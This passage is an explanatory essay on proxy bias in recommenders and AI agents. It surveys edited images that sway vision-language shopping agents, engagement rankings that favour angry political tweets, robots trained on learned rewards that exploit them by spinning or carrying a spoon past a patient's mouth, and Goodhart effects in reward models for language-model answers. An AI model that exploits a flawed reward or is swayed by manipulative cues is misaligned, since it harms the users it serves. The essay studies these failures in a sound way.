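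Length is a visible feature that also distorts the usual measures of satisfaction. Suppose two videos are equally interesting, and each loses half of its remaining viewers every 30 seconds. Half of the viewers finish a 30-second video, but only about 6% finish a two-minute one, so completion rate makes the short video look eight times as good. Watch time has the opposite bias, because the average viewer spends 22 seconds on the short video and 41 on the long one.

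*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) warns that a feedback loop can strengthen the bias towards long videos, because length affects both which videos a service shows and how long people watch them. *Alleviating Video-Length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation* (2023) confirms in real data that longer videos have higher average view times.

Completion is still a fair way to compare covers for one film, because the film is equally long under each cover, but not to compare films of different lengths. The same problem affects the TikTok results for the clickbait method, since finishing a video counted as a sign of satisfaction.

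He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use wedding videos to explain why removing length from a model's inputs doesn't solve the problem in *Addressing Confounding Feature Issue for Causal Recommendation*. People who make wedding videos tend to choose long running times and touching music. A model without data on length can learn that people often don't finish videos with touching music, and it will then give videos with that music lower scores. The video's maker is a common cause of its length and music, and length affects whether people finish, so the music is correlated with finishing.

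Their solution is to give the model length during training and average it out when ranking. The model predicts how likely user $u$ would be to finish a video with other features $x$ at each of six lengths $a$, and weights each prediction by how common that length is:

$$\text{score}(u, x) = \sum_a P(\text{finish} \mid u, x, a)\, P(a).$$

This is the back-door adjustment described earlier, with length in place of plot. It effectively compares all videos at the same mix of lengths, so short videos get no advantage from being short.

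He and colleagues tested this on 19.4 million views by 18,019 users of the Chinese video service Kuaishou. They trained models on which videos people finished and tested them on which videos people liked, because likes had almost no correlation with length. They also included the clickbait method, with length as the visible feature:

| Method | Liked videos that reached the top ten |
|---|---|
| Length used as an ordinary input | 7.8% |
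| Length left out | 7.6% |
| Clickbait method applied to length | 7.6% |
| Training that strips out all information related to length | 8.8% |
| Averaging over lengths | 10.9% |

The clickbait method gave no benefit here. A likely explanation is that it subtracts the direct effect of length but doesn't correct for links through features such as the music. Two of the researchers who made the comparison had also worked on the clickbait method, so the result doesn't come from a rival group.

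Likes are a better test than whether viewers finish a video, but only some viewers press the like button, and their tastes may differ from those of the rest. Averaging over lengths also ignores good reasons to care about length, such as having only five minutes before a train. A service could let viewers set a maximum length, then rank the remaining videos by their corrected scores.

### Models that choose from pictures

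The shopping agents described earlier run on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Researchers also use such models to simulate shoppers. Testing how the models respond to pictures is much cheaper than testing people, because a researcher can show a model thousands of edited versions of a picture.

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) measured the effect of images on choices between products, houses, hotels and job candidates, using 100 images of each. An image editor made each picture more appealing while keeping the same object, person or place, and further rounds of automatic feedback refined the edits. Nine models then chose between pictures of two different items, each in its original or edited form. They saw every pair in both orders so that the researchers could spot answers that depended on order.

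The analysis treats choices as revealed preferences. It assumes that each picture has a hidden appeal $U$, and that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_a - U_b)}}.$$

On this scale, a picture chosen over its rival 73% of the time is one unit more appealing. The first round of editing raised a picture's chance of being chosen by about 20 to 40 percentage points. With two of the three methods for refining the edits, later rounds often added another 10 to 30 points.

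In an online experiment, 154 participants chose original pictures in about 30% of the comparisons that included them, pictures with a single round of editing in 56% to 62%, and refined pictures in 62% to 68%. People therefore partly share the models' tendency to choose edited pictures, though this doesn't make it a good basis for choosing a hotel.

Many edits also changed more than the presentation. Hotel rooms gained plants, warm lighting and more luxurious furniture, and job candidates gained formal clothes. A guest may well care about the furniture, and could sensibly choose the edited room if the picture were accurate. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits could add real value, which is hard to measure. Their percentages therefore combine the effects of cues and of features that could be good reasons for a choice.

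As a possible defence, they had an image editor even out irrelevant differences between two pictures before a model chose between them. Three passes reduced the advantage of edited pictures more than one pass did, but didn't eliminate it. The models' answers also became more dependent on the order of the pictures. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, found that image changes people can't see moved items up the rankings of recommenders that use images, even where the images added little accuracy.

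### Separating the product from its label and position

When a vision-language model picks a product from a picture of a shelf, it usually answers with a letter printed beside the product. If the product labelled A is always at the top left, the model could be choosing it because of the product, the letter or the position. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, separated these three effects using artificial shelves of 12 products from the same category. They used 12 arrangements, so that each product appeared in every position once, and assigned the letters in reading order, reverse order or random order.

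They then fitted a model in which the chance of choosing product $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp(\alpha_{\text{letter}} + \gamma_{\text{position}} + \delta_{\text{product}}).$$

Moving the products separates $\gamma$ from $\delta$, and changing the order of the letters separates $\alpha$ from $\gamma$. An investigator could use the same design for any cue that a service can move independently of the item.

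The three commercial models in the study were Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The letter A multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by between 2.3 and 8.8, compared with an average letter. Being on the top shelf instead of the bottom multiplied the odds by between 1.9 and 3.3, compared with about 1.1 for people choosing from shelf photographs in earlier research. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash favoured the bottom shelf, now at the top of the image. These two models were therefore responding to the picture's layout rather than the shelf's height, and the position effects found in shopping agents may have a similar cause.

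These cues had much less influence when the models had a clear goal. The models chose correctly 90% to 96% of the time when asked to meet a specific need that only one product on the shelf could satisfy. The effects of letter and position were similar across product categories, so Kim and colleagues could estimate them in some categories and subtract them in others. With 12 answers per shelf, this raised the correlation between the estimated and reference product rankings from 0.44 to 0.54 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.52 for GPT-6 Luna. The reference rankings came from the models' own choices across many shelves, so the correction helps recover a model's preferences rather than a shopper's.

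To compare the models with real shoppers, the researchers simulated households from a US purchase panel. They described each household by its purchases in weeks 1 to 39, had the models shop for it, and compared the simulated baskets with its actual purchases in weeks 40 to 53. On average, a category in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1% of the household's later trips. Copying one of the household's earlier trips scored 28.8%, so the models added little when given a full purchase history.

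They added more when they had only average purchase rates for the household's age group and a short description of the household. The simulated differences between groups, such as richer and poorer households, correlated with the real differences at 0.30 and 0.25 in two samples, compared with 0.13 for a regression trained on 383 households. These correlations are still weak. Two of the three researchers work for a company, Intellicia, and the third created the simulated store.

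A "SPECIAL" sign multiplied simulated purchases of a product by 1.40, close to the 1.37 to 1.54 measured for displays in real shops. This match helps a retailer predict sales, but it also means that a simulated shopper can reproduce people's responses to cues along with their tastes. An investigator who wants to know what shoppers value therefore needs to test simulated choices with the same experiments and follow-up questions as real clicks.

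## Measuring the gap between recommendations and stated preferences

To find out how many of the films at the top of a viewer's list she would rather not see there, an investigator has to ask her what she wants and compare her answers with the list. A thumbnail experiment doesn't show this, because it only measures how many more clicks a film gets when its thumbnail includes a face.

### Ways to ask

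The most direct way to measure the gap is to show people one item at a time and ask whether they want to see it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this in an audit of Twitter, now X, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Each participant spent half an hour answering several questions about roughly twenty tweets and received $10. By one estimate cited in the paper, people see about 30 tweets in a session, so this method can cover only a small sample of a feed.

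Ratings given after watching a film are better informed, but collecting each one takes the length of the film, and only people who chose the film can give one. These ratings therefore provide little information about films the viewer passed over, and none about films the service never showed her.

A user can also build her own list from a pool of items. This shows her preferences about the list as a whole, such as wanting news from both political sides. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 people aged 19 to 24 arranged posts from a pool of 15 in interviews of about an hour each. Two of them wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and their feeds ended up close to one ranked by engagement.

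In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to interview people and turned each person's answers into a written specification for a feed. A specification can apply to far more items than anyone could rate. But a model has to interpret it, so when a user dislikes the resulting feed, either the specification or the model's interpretation may be at fault.

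With any of these methods, people may say they want what they think they ought to want, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. For example, someone may ask for fact-checked news because asking for gossip is embarrassing. In the study of young adults, participants designed a feed for an invented person, which removed some of the pressure to look good, but people may choose differently for a stranger than for themselves.

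Vague questions produce answers that are hard to use. The Twitter participants said whether they wanted to see "tweets like" the one on the screen, so a "no" could refer to its topic, its author or its tone. Users' own requests are often just as vague. One person in the study by Popowski and colleagues asked for news about "my community", which the interviewer had to clarify meant northeast Ohio.

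Users may also answer strategically. One of the young adults recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then seeing many similar ones. After that, someone might say "no" to a post she enjoyed because she doesn't want fifty more. A researcher can estimate how much this matters by telling a random half of participants that their answers will change their feeds and the other half that they won't. If the two groups answer differently, some people are trying to steer the system.

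### Two measures of the gap

The simpler measure is the share of top items that the user doesn't want:

$$U_k = \frac{\text{number of unwanted items in the top } k}{k}.$$

Suppose a recommender ranks four films A, B, C, D. The viewer would rank them C, A, D, B, and doesn't want B at all. Then $U_2$ is 50% and $U_4$ is 25%.

This measure needs only a yes or no for each item, but it doesn't account for the order within the top $k$ or for films left out of it that she would have loved. If she doesn't want 20% of her top ten, the ranking may be poor or the catalogue may contain few films she wants, so the investigator should also calculate the share for a second list, such as one in date order.

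Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares two whole rankings and gives the most weight to agreement near the top. Let $A_d$ be the share of items that the first $d$ places of the two lists have in common. Then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\theta)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} \theta^{\,d-1} A_d,$$

where $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight falls with depth. For lists of $n$ items, a simple version stops at $n$ and divides by the total weight, so that identical lists still score 1:

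$$\text{RBO}_n = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{n} \theta^{\,d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{n} \theta^{\,d-1}}.$$

For the four films, with $\theta = 0.5$, the calculation is:

| Depth | Recommender | Viewer | Share in common | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | C, A | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, A, D | 2/3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | C, A, D, B | 1 | 0.125 |

The weighted sum is 0.54 and the total weight is 1.875, so the score is 0.29. Two lists in random order share a fraction $d/4$ of their first $d$ films on average, which gives a score of 0.43. The recommender therefore agrees with this viewer less than a shuffled list would on average. Kendall's tau is at its chance level here, but RBO is below its chance level because the lists disagree most at the top.

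The rank-biased overlap (RBO) score depends on $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.9$, the same two lists score 0.50 and a random order scores 0.59, so an investigator should fix $\theta$ in advance and report the chance level. RBO also counts every difference in order as a disagreement, even if the viewer would be equally happy with A or C first.

### The Twitter audit

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in shuffled order. When asked if they wanted to see tweets like each one, they could answer "no", "indifferent"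 or "yes", scored as −1, 0 and 1.

| | Newest first | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: "no" | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| All tweets: "yes" | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| Political tweets: "no" | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Political tweets: "yes" | 59.8% | 55.7% |

Across all tweets, the unwanted share was almost the same in both timelines, and Twitter's ranking had a slightly higher average score. But the political tweets it selected were clearly less welcome than those in the newest-first timeline. The overall figures don't show this difference because the ranking did slightly better on non-political tweets.

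Participants thought 62% of the political tweets in Twitter's ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first timeline. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking increased the time people spent on the site. So the ranking that kept people on the site longer also chose political tweets they wanted less. Anger may be the cue responsible, but the audit can't show this because it didn't vary anger separately from everything else in a tweet.

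The newest-first timeline is also an imperfect record of what users want, because some of the accounts people follow are ones the ranking showed them. An engagement-based ranking therefore gradually influences the timeline it is compared against.

The researchers also built a third timeline from the same tweets by choosing the ten with the highest scores for each person and breaking ties at random. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, more happiness, and less hostility between political groups. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side.

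The three-point scale provided little information for choosing this timeline's tweets. The two original timelines had 2.35 tweets in common on average, so each person judged about 18 different tweets and wanted about 11 of them. For a typical person, this timeline included ten of those 11 and left one out at random. A finer scale would have separated the tweets people were eager to see from those they merely accepted.

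The unwanted share can't be used to evaluate the third timeline, because the same answers determined which tweets went into it. Anyone who rejected fewer than half of the tweets would get a timeline with no unwanted tweets, however unreliable the answers were. To test a ranking based on stated preferences, an investigator has to keep some answers out of the ranking and test it only on those. The pool was also small, and about half of it came from Twitter's ranking. A platform that could choose from millions of tweets might find, for example, more civil posts from the other side.

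### Further from the engagement feed than chance

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* began with a survey of 20 people. They scrolled through eight posts for a minute and reacted as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with those sources more.

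The survey doesn't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one. They also set a fairly low threshold, counting a person as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content no more than one coin. Ten coins divided equally among eight posts come to 1.25 each, so giving a post one coin doesn't mean rejecting it.

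In the interviews, each participant picked one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They decided which values should guide that person's feed, then ranked or discarded each of 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook, and also generated random feeds from the same pool. Measured by rank-biased overlap (RBO), the participants' feeds were on average less similar to the engagement feed than the random feeds were, by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

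A random feed will put some of the most engaging posts near the top by chance, so a participant's feed can be further from the engagement feed than a random one only if the participant tends to move those posts down or discard them, as the viewer in the four-film example did with B. If participants' values had been unrelated to engagement, their feeds would have been about as close to the engagement feed as random ones. Instead, participants discarded posts they considered biased or badly sourced, and described the top of the engagement feed as full of memes and provocation.

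The researchers compared what participants thought an invented person should see with what attracted the most reactions from Facebook users in general. This doesn't show how far any participant's own recommendations were from her wishes. Participants' feeds were, however, closer than the engagement feed to the preferences they had expressed with coins, so participants probably drew partly on their own tastes. Two others approached the task as a company would and tried to keep the invented person on the site, which will have reduced the measured gap.

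### What an interview adds

Popowski and colleagues asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. A randomly chosen half then talked to the AI interviewer about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover and what makes a good post. The other half wrote a second description after reading instructions to consider much the same things. A language model used each description to choose from 20,000 Bluesky posts, and everyone rated the top 20 posts from their two feeds.

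After an interview, 48% of people preferred the new feed and 29% preferred the one based on their first description. Among people who had only read the instructions, the figures were 33% and 28%. The interview also reduced the share of posts that people disliked from 28% to 22%.

Part of the gap between a feed and what a user wants can come from the user's first description. One participant asked for sports scores and highlights and got a feed mostly about soccer. The interviewer then asked which leagues mattered, and the next feed concentrated on American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Comparing the first feed with the first description would not have revealed the problem.

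The interview also changed how people judged posts. Compared with people who had talked to the interviewer, those who had only read instructions had 1.36 times the odds of giving a higher rating to a post from their first feed. The researchers suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. Investigators therefore shouldn't compare the share of unwanted posts between groups if one group answered more searching questions than the other.

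Some people found their new feeds repetitive, and a *Star Wars* fan got posts that had nothing to do with *Star Wars*. The database probably contained few posts that met every requirement in the longer specification, so posts that met several minor requirements could rank above posts that met the main one.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning more about people's wishes. The interviewer's specifications were long scoring guides with examples of good and bad posts, while people's own descriptions were often just a few sentences. The ranking model may have worked better because it had a scoring guide. A fairer comparison would have a model expand each person's own description into the same format without asking questions.

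### Measuring preferences before recommending anything

On a real service, earlier recommendations may have influenced the preferences an investigator wants to measure. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) avoided this with a laboratory experiment that measured preferences first. The items were lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. Each of the 284 people in the analysis stated the lowest sure amount they would accept instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. Someone who would accept less than $5 dislikes risk, and Schleef used each person's answer to calculate what every lottery was worth to them.

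One algorithm ranked lotteries by their worth to the person. The other also considered what they would cost a platform. Its score for a lottery that pays $c_k$ with probability $p_k$ was

$$\sum_k p_k \left(\frac{c_k}{10}\right)^{1-\omega} - \frac{\sum_k p_k c_k}{10},$$

where $\omega$ is higher for people who dislike risk more. For someone with $\omega = 0.5$, a certain $5 scores $0.71 - 0.50 = 0.21$, and an even chance of $5 or $10 scores $0.85 - 0.75 = 0.10$. The second lottery never pays less than the first and may pay twice as much, but the algorithm ranks it lower because it costs more.

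Each participant chose from ten lists made by each algorithm. Participants knew that there were two algorithms but not how either worked. With the second algorithm, they chose lotteries whose average payout was $0.70 lower than with the first. The sure amount they would have accepted in exchange was $0.57 lower per choice. They picked the top-ranked lottery 21% of the time, compared with 45% for the first algorithm, so they responded to the worse ranking by choosing from further down the list. They couldn't fully make up for it, probably in part because the algorithm decided which ten of the 20 available lotteries each list showed.

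This is more informative than an unwanted share because it shows how much people lose from a worse ranking. But it requires a value for every item, which Schleef could calculate only because the lotteries differed in nothing but their probabilities. It also relies on a single answer about risk, so any error in that answer affects all the values.

People could then spend part of a $1 allowance to improve their chance of getting one of the algorithms for ten more rounds. On average they paid 14 cents towards the better one, but the amount was largely unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef concludes that letting consumers choose between algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

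The price makes this weaker evidence than it seems. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100%, which made sense only if that algorithm was worth at least $2 more than the other. The difference was always smaller than that, so someone who judged both algorithms perfectly and cared only about the payout would have paid nothing. Still, an investigator can't assume that users choosing between two recommenders will pick the one that suits them better, or know how much better it is.

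### Longer visits and better visits

Services have far more data on how long people stay than on what people say they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to explain why a longer visit may not be a better one, even if the service only wants to make its users happy. They compare the service to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host won't refill the bowl.

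In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
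- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self until then.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time an item takes.

If the visit is worth making, the reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, the user leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, which adds another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. These definitions give the expected number of items in a visit, $L$, and its net value to the user, $V$:

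$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad V = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{Wp}{1-p}.$$

With $W = 1$, four kinds of content compare as follows:

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | $\bar v$ | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
| More valuable | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 11 | 9 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 21 | 9 |

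The content that keeps people longest may not be the best for them, for two reasons. More tempting items make visits longer, but the user gains nothing from the extra items and loses time on them. More valuable items improve the visit without making it longer, so selecting content by visit length alone does not favor them.

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the net value is negative. If the service makes the content at the starting point increasingly tempting, visits lengthen from 11 items to almost 15, but the user stops visiting once $p$ passes 5/6. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. A service that increased $p$ in small steps would see engagement improve after each one until $p$ passed 5/6 and the visits stopped.

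The bottom row shows that longer visits can also be good for users. The second and fourth kinds of content both lengthen visits, but the second makes users worse off and the fourth makes them better off. Visit length alone isn't enough to distinguish them, though Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of other data can help. One source would be a survey asking a sample of users whether their last visit was worth the time.

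The model gives no weight to what the impulsive self enjoys. Someone who laughs at twenty videos she hadn't planned to watch may not think the last ten were worthless. The model assumes she regrets them, which an investigator can check by asking her.

### Checking the reasons as well as the items

A recommender can choose only films that a viewer wants and still rely on a spurious proxy. If nearly all the well-plotted films in a test have a face on the thumbnail, a ranker that detects only faces will have a low unwanted share and a high RBO. An investigator may still notice the problem by examining explanations of the recommendations.

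An explanation is preference-inconsistent when it mentions something the viewer doesn't care about, even if it is true of the film. "Recommended because it was filmed in Lisbon" may be accurate, but it is no reason to watch for someone who chooses films for their plots. Checking the facts won't reveal this, so the investigator also has to compare the explanation with the viewer's own reasons. The investigator should ask for those reasons before the viewer sees any explanations, because people readily accept reasons that others suggest.

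Suppose an investigator checks 200 explanations in this way and gets these results:

| | Mentions one of the viewer's reasons | Mentions something else |
|---|---|---|
| True of the film | 120 | 60 |
| False | 12 | 8 |

Of the 200 explanations, 180 (90%) would pass a fact-check. But 60 of those are inconsistent with the viewer's stated preferences, so only 120 (60%) are both true and relevant. Before counting the 60 as failures, the investigator should show them to the viewer, since some may describe tastes the viewer has but didn't state.

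Even a true and relevant explanation may have nothing to do with why the recommender chose the film, especially if a separate language model wrote the text. To check, the investigator can edit the ranker's input, changing only the feature that the explanation mentions, and see whether the film's score changes. If the explanation cites the plot but the score changes only when the face on the thumbnail does, the ranker is relying on a spurious proxy that the explanation omits.

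### Whether alignment with users can be measured

A Netflix engineer has objected that people call for aligned recommenders, but nobody has said how to measure alignment with users. One workable method is to ask a random sample of users for their reasons, then have them judge a shuffled list of the recommender's top ten items and ten items from a comparison list, without telling them which items came from which list. The investigator can ask the same users again after they have watched something. The Twitter audit used a browser extension and a survey to do the central part of this from outside the company.

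A sample of 500 people can be enough to detect the gap. Suppose the true unwanted shares are 22% and 16%, roughly as they were for political tweets. If each person judges one item from each list, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points. With ten items from each list, it would be about 0.8 points if all the answers were independent. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the standard error is probably between these two figures, which is small enough to detect a six-point gap.

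The investigator also needs to know how consistent people's rankings are. If some participants rank the same films again a week later, the RBO between their two rankings is a realistic upper target for a recommender. A recommender that scores 0.75 against a viewer's ranking has little room to improve if the viewer's own two rankings score only 0.80 against each other.

The engineer raises a real difficulty, because a viewer's first description of her preferences, her answers after an interview and her ratings after watching may all differ. No measurement can settle which should count. A service should decide this before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever makes its recommender look best.

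## Why the gap can stay hidden in a narrow set of items and appear in a wide one

A recommender that ranks films by their thumbnails can do well on a short list of familiar films, placing few unwanted films near the top and keeping the order close to the viewer's own. The same model can do badly on the full catalogue for the same viewer. This can happen in several ways, and more than one can affect the same service.

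### When the cue and the reason always go together

If every film with a good plot in a test has a face on its thumbnail and no other film does, a ranker that detects only faces will pass the test, however many viewers take part. A ranker that scores plots would give the same results on those films, so the two differ only on films outside the test.

A few exceptions in the catalogue can reveal the gap only if the test includes them. If plot and face go together in 99% of films, a random sample of ten films will contain no exception about 90% of the time.

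The film service's own model learned from a catalogue in which faces usually accompanied good plots, so it expects clicks on 42% of films with a face and 18% of films without one. Now the service takes on new suppliers. Half of their films have good plots, as before, but their designers put faces on 90% of the films with poor plots and only 20% of the films with good ones, perhaps hoping that a face will make up for a weak story. Viewers still click on 50% of good-plot films and 10% of the rest. If the service shows 1,000 of the new films once each, it can expect these results:

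| New films | Number | Clicks | Click rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a face | 550 | 95 | 17% | 42% |
| Without a face | 450 | 205 | 46% | 18% |

The model now usually gets the order backwards. If one good-plot film and one poor-plot film are picked at random and ranked by whether they have a face, with a coin toss to break ties, the good-plot film comes first 80% of the time among the old films and 15% of the time among the new ones.

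Pooling the two catalogues makes the problem harder to see. Across 1,000 old and 1,000 new films, the click rates are 29% with a face and 31% without. An investigator would correctly conclude from these totals that faces hardly matter to viewers, but could miss that the model relies on them. Comparing predictions with clicks separately for each supplier would reveal that reliance.

### Models that pass the test and fail in use

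Simulated robots provide clearer evidence than films because researchers know exactly what the robot was supposed to learn. Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) trained models to predict which of two robot movements was better, using 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks. They tested each model on comparisons held back from training, then trained one robot to maximize the model's score and another to maximize the true reward.

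| Task | Accuracy on held-back pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned model scored its own robot's poor movements higher than the other robot's successful ones, so too little training does not explain the failures. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward makes few errors on held-out data but produces bad behaviour when a system optimises it.

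The feeding robot's training data varied too little. In nearly every movement, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The model rewarded moving the spoon back, so the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

The reaching robot folded up its arm and spun. Arm speed had only a slight correlation with success in the training data, but the robot could spin much faster than in any of the examples, so even a small weight on speed added a lot to the score. A recommender could make the same mistake if it learned a small weight on thumbnail brightness from ordinary thumbnails and the wider catalogue contained some extremely bright ones.

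Higher accuracy on held-back pairs didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. When the researchers added noise to the preferences, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. Missing information had an even larger effect. When the feeding model had no data on the food on the spoon, the success rate of the robot trained with it fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without that data. A film model without data on plots has a similar limitation.

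These results can't show how often such failures occur, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibited them and generated the preferences by computer. A recommender can choose only from films that exist, whereas a robot can produce movements that nobody has tried, so ranking a catalogue is a weaker kind of optimisation, though it gets stronger as the catalogue grows.

If the data don't show which feature matters, what a model learns may depend on chance. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a goal square, in some cases while holding a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Calm water therefore predicts success if the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, but an agent rewarded for calm water can earn that reward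 by stopping anywhere.

Chen and colleagues ran each training method five times on every task. The methods differed mainly in how many of the five runs learned to reward the spurious feature, so the same method could learn the intended goal in one run and the spurious one in another. A method that chose the most informative comparisons to ask about failed less often, though they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

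### Choosing from a longer list

The gap can also grow when the added films are just like the old ones, because a longer list contains more films the model overrates.

Let a film's score be $S = V + E$, where $V$ is its true value to the viewer and $E$ is the model's error. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A high score is then half value and half luck on average:

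$$E[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

Let $m_n$ be the expected value of the best of $n$ films. The standard deviation of scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of values, so the highest of $n$ scores averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, and the film with that score has an expected value of $m_n/\sqrt{2}$. With 10 candidates, the film the service picks has an average value of 1.09, while the best available film averages 1.54. With 100 candidates, the averages are 1.77 and 2.51, and with 10,000 they are 2.72 and 3.85.

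The viewer still gets a better film from the longer list, but the shortfall from the best available film grows from 0.45 to 1.13. The score also becomes more misleading. With 10,000 candidates, the top film's score averages 5.45, twice the film's actual value to the viewer.

Rare, large errors have a different effect. Consider a model that scores every film perfectly except for one in 1,000, whose misleading thumbnail adds 10 to its score. Such a film beats practically any honest film in the same candidate set. The chance that at least one is present among $n$ candidates is $1 - 0.999^n$, which gives these results:

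| Candidates | Best film available | Chosen film, normal error | Chance of a misleading film | Chosen film, rare large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 1.50 |

With ten candidates, the model with rare errors looks nearly perfect and easily beats the one with normal errors. With 1,000, it does much worse. A service that compared the two on sets of ten would choose the wrong model for its full catalogue. The model with rare errors recovers slightly with 10,000 because the set then contains about ten misleading films, and the model picks the best of them.

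An investigator would need to sample about 3,000 films at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one misleading film. Viewers would see one much sooner, because the ranker puts it at the top whenever it is among the candidates.

### Errors with heavy tails

The misleading film is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Two studies show how much this property matters when the error is independent of true value.

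El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They examine the correlation between score and true value among only the highest-scoring items. If true value and error are both normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as the selection narrows, and true value continues to rise.

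If true value has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, the average value of the chosen items rises at first as the service becomes more selective, then falls sharply to what it would have been with no selection. During the fall, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top items, so those with the highest scores tend to be worse.

If a film needs a score of at least 10 to reach the top of the list, a film with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and a film worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. When the error's probability density falls as the fourth power of its size, errors above a given threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. Among films that reach the top, those worth 0 therefore have an average score of 15, and those worth 1 have an average score of 14.5.

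If the error is normally distributed, the average amount by which it exceeds the required error shrinks as the required error grows, so the better film comes out ahead. If the error is exponentially distributed, that amount stays the same, and further selection neither helps nor hurts.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective a service can safely be when errors follow a power law and true value is limited. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9 across all items, selecting less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A service that shows ten films out of 10,000 is even more selective, since it picks the top 0.1%.

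The rule overstates the risk of harm if some films are exceptionally good. In one example, true value also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, and the harm appeared only at around the top one in four million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach compatible conclusions about models that score language models' answers. They prove that if the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value of items above a cut-off score approaches the average for all items as the cut-off rises. Items with very high scores are then about as good for users as average ones. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value instead grows without limit.

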